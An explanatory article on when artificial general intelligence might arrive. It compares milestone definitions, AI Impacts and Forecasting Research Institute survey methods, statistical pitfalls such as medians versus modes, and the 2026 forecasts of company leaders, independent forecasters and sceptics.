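# When artificial general intelligence will arrive, and why forecasts of it are hard to test

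## What does a forecast of AGI claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Researchers, company leaders and professional forecasters have published dates for its arrival for decades. The dates bear on questions such as how soon governments need rules for AGI and how urgent research on its safety is. Some people think AGI is already here. Others expect it at dates ranging from 2027 to the middle of the century and beyond.

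Two forecasts from 2026 show the range. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that the median member of a standing panel of experts put AGI at 2050.

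These two forecasts, 23 years apart, are about different systems. One is about a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that an AI company would choose over the best human AI researchers in the world. It might be useless at law or accountancy, and the company might never sell it. The panel forecast when there would be a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both forecasts could be right, with the Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027 and the panel's system not until 2050.

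The two groups still disagree when their forecasts cover more similar events. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That event is much closer to the one the panel forecast, but the median panelist gave the panel's version only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming that it happens before 2100. Some of the gap may be due to timing, since the panel answered in April and May and the AI Futures Project moved its dates sharply on evidence from the autumn. Most of it looks like a real dispute about how fast AI will improve, though not the dispute that "2027 against 2050" suggests.

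### Five milestones

Forecasters who want to be exact tend to avoid the word AGI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly replaces it with narrower milestones. Three of the five milestones below come from that model, and the other two come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. They are listed roughly from easiest to hardest.

An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI that takes over programming at a leading AI company. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the milestone as the point when such a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The paper's model uses a stricter test. If the system replaced every human coder at a present-day company, work would have to go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI, with the system using no more than 5%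 of the company's computing power. An AI could pass this test by quickly building any experiment described to it, without bugs, even if it had no idea which experiments were worth running.

The AI Futures Project calls this missing skill research taste, which means setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must qualify as an AC and have enough research taste to replace a research staff in which everyone is as good as the company's best researcher, using only 1% of the company's computing power. A SAR could run the whole programme for building the next language model but still be poor at other work, such as giving tax advice.

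Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) closes that gap, because it is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo and colleagues mean TED-AI when they do use "AGI" in charting their own past forecasts. To pass their test, a system given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare must be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, since there may not be enough chips, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI-relevant computing power. A TED-AI could design a house and handle the permits but might be unable to install the wiring.

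High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the main milestone in AI Impacts' survey, includes physical work. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues define it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". That includes electrical wiring, which was also one of 39 tasks they asked researchers to forecast separately. The definition excludes tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. It also concerns feasibility, not adoption, so HLMI could arrive before machines have replaced any electricians.

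Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point when machines could do every occupation, as opposed to every task, better and more cheaply than people. It is hard to describe a system that would reach HLMI but not FAOL, because coordinating the tasks in an occupation is arguably a task too. A machine might beat surgeons at reading scans, cutting, stitching and talking to the family, but if it could not coordinate these tasks through a day when the plan kept changing, it would arguably fall short of HLMI as well. Grace and colleagues remark that reaching HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to mean that it is close, and the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, likewise observes that occupations are just bundles of tasks. The researchers in the survey nonetheless put the even-odds date for FAOL at 2116, 69 years after their date for HLMI. FAOL comes last in this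 list because people date it last, although the definitions alone would not put it there.

The panel's version of AGI and TED-AI also have no fixed order. The panel's version requires less skill (the 90th percentile instead of the top expert) but wider coverage (every mainly non-physical occupation instead of 95% of remote jobs), and it adds a price limit. Even where the order is clear, the gaps between milestones are not. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, getting from a SAR to AI far beyond the best humans sometimes takes months, because automated research speeds up further research, but sometimes progress stalls until more computing power is available. Someone who expects it to take months will treat a forecast of SAR as nearly a forecast of everything after it, while someone who expects a stall can accept SAR in 2027 and still think 2050 is a sensible date for AGI.

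### From a date to a distribution

A careful forecast spreads probability over many dates instead of naming one. It gives a probability that AGI will arrive by 2030, a higher one for 2040, and usually leaves some probability for "much later or never". For the survey's HLMI forecast, for example, Grace and colleagues asked each researcher in October 2023 for three points, each pairing a year with a probability. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves of the 1,714 people whose answers they could use. The averaged curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

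These figures put the probability of HLMI by 2035 between 10% and 50%. 80,000 Hours puts the 25% point in the early 2030s, which raises the lower bound to 25%. A more precise estimate requires an assumption about how the probability grows. If HLMI has the same chance of arriving in each year after 2023, provided it has not arrived already, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, then the yearly chance is just under 3%. That gives 11% by 2027, very near the survey's own figure, and 29% by 2035.

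So the survey gives about a 30% chance that HLMI will be feasible by 2035. That is well short of likely, though most people would not ignore such a chance of something this large. The same curve gives a 50% chance that HLMI will still not be feasible in 2047.

The sentence "AI researchers predict 2047" leaves out nearly all of this. It suggests that little will happen by 2035 and that an arrival in 2060 would be a surprise, neither of which the curve supports. It also omits the milestone, which matters because the same survey produced 2116 for a milestone that sounds almost identical. And it makes an average sound like a consensus, when many of the researchers didn't predict 2047 and individual answers ranged from the next few years to hundreds of years away.

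An averaged curve can be wide because each person is unsure or because people disagree, and the median doesn't show which. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each account for roughly half of the variation in forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, across all its questions.

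The figure of 2047 is a median, the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The mode is the single most likely year, and for AGI it can fall years before the median because these distributions are lopsided. AGI can't arrive earlier than the present, but it can arrive very late. Eli Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder had its 10% point in mid-2027, its 50% point five years later in mid-2032, and its 90% point more than fifty years after that, in 2085.

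Confusing the mode with the median has already led to inaccurate news reports. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) took its title from a mode, and its authors' medians were somewhat later. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the co-author's blog Astral Codex Ten, explained at the time that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, while 2027 remained his most likely year. When the group released a new model some months later, several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, compared the old mode with the new model's output under median settings and reported that the authors had pushed back their date. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrected them. The authors' forecasts had become later over those months, but part of the reported delay came from comparing two different statistics.

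### Conditions, rulings and track records

Many AGI forecasts are also conditional: they say what will happen provided that something else holds. The panel's 2050 is one of these. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, as the panel defines it, would arrive before 2100, and gave 2050 as the median date if it does. Multiplying through, the unconditional chance by 2050 is about 40%, and even odds come only in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because it combines medians from two questions.)

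The forecast of a SAR in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The same post calls for such a slowdown. If companies or governments bring one about, 2027 could pass without a SAR and the forecast would be neither right nor wrong. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" when forecasting HLMI, but not when forecasting FAOL. This difference may explain a little of the gap between the two forecasts.

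Resolution is the ruling on whether a forecast event has happened, under criteria written beforehand. For the panel, AGI counts as reached when more than half of the panelists agree that it exists, so strictly speaking the experts were predicting when most of them would hold that opinion. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's article describes the standard as beating the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes it as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. An AI lawyer better than nine in ten human lawyers, but worse than the best, would meet only the first standard.

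Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 10% likely will happen. Checking this takes many resolved forecasts, and the arrival of HLMI can supply only one. The survey's 10% could be reasonable whether or not HLMI arrives by the end of 2027, since events with a one-in-ten chance do sometimes happen.

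Organisers select superforecasters for their accurate records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve soon. Most AI researchers have never had occasion to show this skill. However, 80,000 Hours warns that success in forecasting near-term current events may not generalise to distant and radically new ones. The median superforecaster on the panel put AGI at 2047, three years earlier than the median expert did under the same condition.

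Even when forecasters use the same milestone and the same statistic, they often disagree. The AI Futures Project considers its own milestone, a SAR, likely in 2027, while the blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability below 50%, though not far below. Such differences leave three questions open: what dates people give once it is clear which event they mean, whether any evidence before the event could show who is right, and how much people's plans should depend on the answer.

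## When do surveyed researchers and forecasting panels expect AGI?

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times since 2016. In the newest survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone that covers every task including physical ones, would arrive by 2042. AI Impacts collected these answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) points out that they were more than 18 months old by then.

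The table gives the 50% dates from all four editions, for HLMI and for full automation of labour (FAOL), which is about occupations instead of tasks. The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Survey fielded | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
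| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

(AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059. Grace and colleagues put the change down to small corrections in the code and the data cleaning.)

Portfolio describes the trend as a fall in the expected time until AGI from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop are due to the passage of time. The other 19 reflect a shift in opinion, and 13 of them came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

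*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent already gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050. That survey polled a different group from AI Impacts, so the later date in AI Impacts' first edition is not evidence that researchers became more sceptical in between. The choice of survey can affect the forecast date as much as a decade of progress can.

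Sampling probably doesn't explain the 13-year drop. AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the old and new venues held similar opinions, and a significance test on part of the sample showed that the shift was far too large to be chance. The drop is hard to interpret because forecasts for narrower achievements, such as folding laundry or coding a payment website, moved much less. On the 32 such questions that were the same in both years, dates came forward by an average of one year, while the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) came forward by 13 years and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) by 48. Of the 18 tasks that also appeared in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in 2023 than in 2016.

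If researchers had concluded that AI was improving much faster than they had thought, the dates for particular tasks should have moved more than they did. Those dates had limited room to move, since respondents already expected most of the tasks within ten years. Still, some of the drop looks like a change in how people felt about the distant future rather than the sum of many specific updates.

### Who answers

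For the last two editions of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach who had published in the relevant year at one of five large AI conferences or in one leading journal. That comes to about 20,000 people. In 2023, 15% responded. In December 2024, it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (10%), of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

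Low response rates are a problem if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% but would predict about 10% for a mailing list this long. The invitation describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so it shouldn't especially attract people who are worried about AI. AI Impacts also sends many reminders and pays respondents about $50 each. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end.

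AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied. Researchers who took their undergraduate degrees in Asia were only 84% as likely to take part as the average invitee, and in 2023 they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else did. A representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date. These checks cover only traits that someone can look up. Grace's best evidence that people's opinions did not bias the sample is that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as the whole sample. However, that answer was about the chance of human extinction, so it is not direct evidence about dates.

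The more serious gap is at the leading AI companies. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey think these companies' researchers are probably under-represented, because the companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. These researchers see new systems first, but their careers, and often their shares, depend on AI progress, so including more of them might not make the forecast better. Their answers would probably make the overall forecast earlier, since they may lean towards the views of their leaders. Murphy and colleagues found that the great majority of forecasts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning of.

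Grace and colleagues write that the researchers they surveyed are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and Grace says in the AI Impacts FAQ that people should treat the numbers as rough estimates. She argues that they are still worth collecting because governments already rely on some guess about AI's future whenever they regulate it or decline to, and the stated guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

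### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives three numbers rather than a full probability curve. Half the sample estimates how many years it will take before HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half estimates how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years.

Respondents gave different forecasts depending on the question format, though both formats should bring out the same belief. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski 2024), a reanalysis that AI Impacts published, lists the raw answers from 2023. In the fixed-probabilities half, the median respondent put the 50% point 20 years away. In the fixed-years half, the median respondent gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years and 50% within 40. The full curves also differ by a factor of two. Grace and colleagues report an even-odds date of 2040 (17 years away) for one half and 2057 (34 years away)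 for the other.

AI Impacts assigned the question formats at random, so the two halves of the sample should not differ in knowledge or beliefs. Perhaps asking about 40 years from now makes 40 years seem like a normal time to wait. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which gives 2047. Using only one format would move the date by seven years in one direction or ten in the other.

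AI Impacts then turns each person's three points into a curve. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves with two adjustable numbers, roughly one for the shape and one for the stretch. This often fits the answers well. For example, the median fixed-probabilities answers for HLMI were 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 50. A suitable gamma curve matches the first two points and reaches 90% after about 53 years.

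But a curve with two adjustable numbers can generally pass through only two of the three points, and some people's answers fit badly. In one of Adamczewski's examples, the respondent thought HLMI or another milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, cutting the chance of failure from 10% to 0.02%. He attributes the worst cases to the way AI Impacts measured a bad fit. Its measure treats a miss of five percentage points as equally bad anywhere on the curve, although falling from 99% to 94% multiplies the chance of failure by six and falling from 50% to 45% raises it by only a tenth. The combined forecast barely changed when he refitted the data with curves that pass exactly through all three points, so this flaw matters mainly for individual curves.

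Choosing how to combine the curves is harder. For each year, AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, which neither of them believes. Adamczewski takes the median instead. The two methods give different results because the answers are lopsided. For HLMI within ten years, the median answer in the fixed-years half was 10%, but the mean was 18%, since about one respondent in seven gave 50% or more. A minority who expect HLMI very soon therefore raise the early part of the published curve, including its 10% chance by 2027, while a minority who doubt that it will ever come lower the later part.

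Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would not work, because a few people gave enormous numbers. Among respondents who named a year for even odds, the median was 20 years away and the mean was 1,310 years away. Some forecasting specialists recommend averaging the odds, which gives more weight to the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance. Adamczewski couldn't apply that method directly, because so many of the fitted curves are at practically 0% or 100% in any given year that they alone determine the result. He prefers the median mostly for convenience, and he rates his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low".

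He is much more confident that a summary should show how far people disagree. The shaded band on AI Impacts' published graph can be mistaken for the range of opinion, but it shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, and it is narrow because the sample is large. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph. Respondents seem not to realise how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot". Yet 15% of those who named an even-odds date put it within 7 years, and another 15% put it 50 or more years away.

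### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The largest effect of wording is the gap between the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). In every edition of the survey, the FAOL date has been more than 50 years later than the HLMI date. The gap was 69 years in 2023. In December 2024 both dates moved earlier, but the gap was still 56 years.

Real differences of opinion between the two groups of respondents can't explain this gap, because AI Impacts randomly assigned the questions. The gap doesn't depend on the fitting either, because it appears in the raw answers that Adamczewski lists. Among respondents asked when the chance would reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 years away for FAOL. Among those asked for the chance within fixed numbers of years, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years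 but FAOL only a 10% chance within 50 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but offer several guesses. Some respondents may have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks. Others may have read FAOL as a question about when employers will replace people, although the instructions were to ignore adoption. The questions leading up to FAOL were also different. Respondents first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. AI Impacts could test this by asking the same questions before the HLMI question.

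Another result from 2023 is much closer to the earlier date. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If a researcher had seen a third of the distance covered in ten years, the rest would take another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This is weak support for the earlier date, because human-level performance in one area of AI falls far short of human-level performance in every task, but the projection also ignores the possibility that progress will speed up.

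Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pools the answers with equal weight. His combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He wants a single figure because articles that report a date from the survey usually give only one of the two. Of 20 articles he checked that cite the 2023 survey, seven gave at least one of the dates, and six of those gave only HLMI. In the summary of *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), AI Impacts also gave only the HLMI date, while acknowledging in passing that leaving out FAOL is biased.

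The pooled date of 2073 is a compromise between two sets of answers that can't both be right. Pooling stops people from picking the date they like, but it doesn't give a better estimate of when anything will happen. Adamczewski acknowledges in a footnote that a purist might call expert opinion on this "undefined or unstable", which seems the most natural reading of the data. Many AI researchers apparently have no settled belief about when machines will be able to do everything, and form one when asked, based on whatever the question's wording brings to mind.

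The newest edition contains another sign of this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that its median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. That is 12 years after the same survey's date for machines that beat people at every task. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, since a machine could be better than every mathematician and still need years for such a problem, but few people would defend the pair if they saw them side by side. (Todd adds that an AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to confirm the proof.)

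The changes between editions are therefore more reliable than the dates themselves, because any bias from a particular wording should be similar each time. Under both wordings, the date has moved earlier twice in a row.

### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids some of these problems. LEAP surveys the same panel every month, whereas AI Impacts draws up a new list of authors for each edition, so the institute can see whether individual panelists have changed their minds. The panel includes AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. LEAP's definition of AGI is also more exact than either of AI Impacts' milestones. Besides setting requirements on skill, coverage and cost, it fixes the human standard at the performance of professionals in 2025, so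 the standard won't rise as AI helps people get better at their jobs.

The panel answered the AGI question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100 and, if it does, a date of 2050. On the same condition, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a conditional date of 2047.

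A median conditional on AGI arriving before 2100 is earlier than the unconditional median, and the gap grows with the forecaster's doubt that AGI will arrive by then. For someone who gives AGI an 80% chance before 2100, the overall chance by any earlier year is 0.8 times the conditional chance, so it reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the panel's 50% point in 2050 and its 75% point in 2065, so a straight line between them puts the unconditional median in 2057 or 2058. By the same multiplication, the overall chance is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. A forecaster who gave AGI only a 50% chance before 2100 could have the same conditional median of 2050 but would not reach an overall chance of 50% until 2100.

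LEAP's dates are later than AI Impacts' 2042, by 8 years on the conditional figure and about 15 on the unconditional one, although its milestone is easier and should come first. LEAP's AGI needs no physical skills and may cost five times as much as a human worker, whereas HLMI has to do everything more cheaply than humans. The LEAP panel also answered 16 months after AI Impacts' respondents, when AI had progressed further.

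Part of the difference between the two dates may be because AI Impacts told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, and because its method of averaging lets a confident minority raise the early part of the curve. LEAP also requires a product that someone can buy, while HLMI only has to be feasible. The rest may come from LEAP's panelists, who include economists and professional forecasters as well as people who build AI. The published figures don't separate these causes, and quoting either date as "what experts think" leaves out a disagreement between two groups of experts.

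LEAP asks panelists to forecast what most of them will agree on, so an honest answer can differ from the date a panelist believes in. A panelist who thinks that AGI will exist in 2040 but that most colleagues will take five years to admit it should answer 2045. Another, who expects colleagues to declare AGI too early, should answer with a year before the one they believe in. The Forecasting Research Institute used questions of this kind in its first LEAP report, and critics, including the blogger titotal, objected that it had presented forecasts of what panelists would say as forecasts of what would happen. The institute then reworded the report, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. The objection matters less for AGI than for a question with a measurable answer, because some person or group will have to judge whether AGI has arrived in any case.

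Repeated surveys of the same panel also show how its views change. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is comparable to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases are modest given that, according to Todd, AI progressed faster than most of the panel's short-range forecasts during those nine months.

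Answers to the same question suggest that many panelists think enormous change could come before AGI. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, but the median expert's overall chance of AGI by 2039 was about 20%. The comparison is loose because one figure is a mean and the other comes from medians. Still, someone who plans around the panel's date for AGI could be surprised much earlier by a change about as important as farming.

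### A poll from October 2026

A small poll by the technology outlet Cybernews is more recent than the AI Impacts and LEAP answers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news article, Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Of these, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In total, almost half thought that AGI would exist by late 2028 and about two-thirds by late 2031. Only 3.9% thought it impossible.

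The 2042 and 2029 forecasts use different definitions, so the gap between them doesn't show that expected timelines shortened by 13 years in under two years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. That definition is much easier to meet than HLMI or LEAP's AGI because it doesn't require the system to cover every occupation and sets no limit on cost. The survey also had only 103 respondents, so a handful of people could shift any of the percentages by several points. Some of the answers seem inconsistent too, since more people said that AGI exists (22.3%) than said that current methods are enough to reach it (19.4%), while 52.4% said that it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

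The poll is still a reason to doubt that the older dates describe what researchers think now. Measuring how far opinion has moved would require asking the HLMI question or LEAP's question again with the same wording.

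## When do company leaders, independent forecasters and sceptics expect it?

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was 90% confident of getting a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He expected it within a few years and thought it could even come in 2026, according to Zvi's blog summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026). The phrase describes a huge number of copies of an AI system working at once, each better than top experts in most fields. That is close to the AI Futures Project's milestone of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

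Amodei's main doubt is about work that is hard to check. AI learns fastest when a computer can mark its answers, for example by running tests on a program, and this training may not carry over well enough to a job like running a company. Even if it doesn't, he said, AI would master everything that can be checked.

By the end of the year, Amodei was talking less about dates and more about slowing down. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that on 30 November Amodei called for a speed limit on AI development. He warned that AI could be nearing recursive self-improvement, where models build more powerful successors without human involvement, but he gave no date for it. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January.

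Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, hasn't recently given a date for AGI. On 1 December he said that progress had accelerated in 2026 and would accelerate again in 2027, as Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports. He added that what people expect AI to do will have "totally changed" by the end of 2027, a prediction too vague to check later. On 30 November, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reprints, he wrote that society will "soon" have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

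In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher, a narrower goal than AGI. A target is what a company is trying to do, so OpenAI could miss it without having made a bad prediction. It could also meet the target years before AGI arrives.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI both gave dates at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Hassabis gave a 50% chance that AI would have all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade, and thought this might take another breakthrough or two. Musk said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and would be by 2027 at the latest. His statement is less of a forecast than Hassabis's, because "smarter than any human" could mean almost anything. Both men spoke months before the models of September 2026.

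### Two people who changed their minds

Patel has interviewed most of the heads of AI companies and has friends who work at those companies, though he isn't an AI researcher himself. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. By October he was telling an interviewer that systems matching people in every cognitive domain were a couple of years off, as quoted in Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026). In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could plausibly come in 2027.

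He thinks AI will be as good as the best human AI researchers in a couple of years, possibly in only months. He expects automated research to then produce so much progress in one year that AI catches up with experts in everything else soon afterwards.

Progress in mathematics did most to change Patel's mind. In 2023, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by the autumn of 2026 they were producing hundreds of research results, including a claimed solution to a Millennium Prize problem. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel largely accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. A proof with no new ideas may disappoint mathematicians, who want to understand something, but an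 AI company mostly wants a training method that works, and it can find out by trying.

His main example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, argues that people could have invented it two years earlier, because other researchers had already found important parts of it. A machine that tirelessly combined known ideas might find the next such design sooner. Hindsight makes the example look more convincing than it is, because a researcher in 2015 had many other combinations to try, and testing each one took computing power.

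Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots, changed his forecast in the same direction that month. He gave no median date, but he now sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), also on Zvi's blog. By superintelligence he means AI so much better than people at almost everything that they would have little chance of competing with or controlling it.

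Christiano's earlier numbers were for a far stranger milestone, when AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy. Asked about this by Patel in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040, but warned that the numbers were months old and "pretty made up".

Christiano's forecast seems to have changed less than the move from 15% by 2030 to 33% by late 2027 suggests. In the interview, he said that a Dyson sphere by 2030 would probably require AI to be doing human jobs within three or four years, so by about 2027. He gave even odds that AI would be smart enough by then, and even odds that a smart enough system could take over jobs without much tedious adaptation. Multiplying these gives 25%, before he subtracted anything for delays. So he already thought there was a real chance of human-level AI by about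 2027. His view has changed most on how far beyond human level AI could be by then.

In 2023 he also gave two reasons for his caution. There was little proof that AI could do very useful intellectual work, and no trend to extrapolate from one year's achievements to the next. He now has some of both, and cites AI's results in mathematics and computer science, and a November report from METR, which evaluates AI models, on how much faster research at Anthropic has become. He still describes his probabilities as subjective. In his lectures that month, reproduced in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he said that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events could supply the number.

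Patel and the AI Futures Project also drew on METR's report, so the cluster of earlier dates in November is weaker evidence than if each forecaster had found something different. Zvi thought the report only confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, and that anyone who believed it should have changed their forecast long before. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default when it is only a possibility.

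### Later dates from people who expect fast progress

Some forecasters take rapid progress seriously and still give later dates. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gives 2040 as his median forecast for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They agreed that the difference wasn't huge and that even a 20% chance was high enough to require a serious plan.

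The forecast of Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, falls in between. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, he defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks AI is in a sense already smart enough. It still gets confused, makes things up and loses track of its situation, but he expects these faults to lessen as models learn to handle longer tasks. A shortage of computing power around 2028 could delay AGI, while recursive self-improvement could bring it forward. He calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking.

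Alexander gives only a 50% chance that AI will actually do half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. He therefore probably expects office work to mostly disappear later than 2034.

The forecasting website Metaculus, which averages predictions from nearly 2,000 people on this question, gave a similar date. In February 2026 its forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year before. Metaculus's definition of AGI includes robotic skills, which most of the company leaders leave out of theirs, but a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs.

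### What the sceptics think is missing

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks the companies are building the wrong kind of system. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, but LeCun argues that human-level intelligence needs a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that lets a person or machine predict what an action will do. A child, for example, can learn what happens when a glass slides off a table without reading about it. In September 2026, the month GPT-6 Astra came out, LeCun repeated his view to the French outlet Alliancy, saying that language models are "not a viable path" (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*), but he gave no date for when human-level intelligence might arrive.

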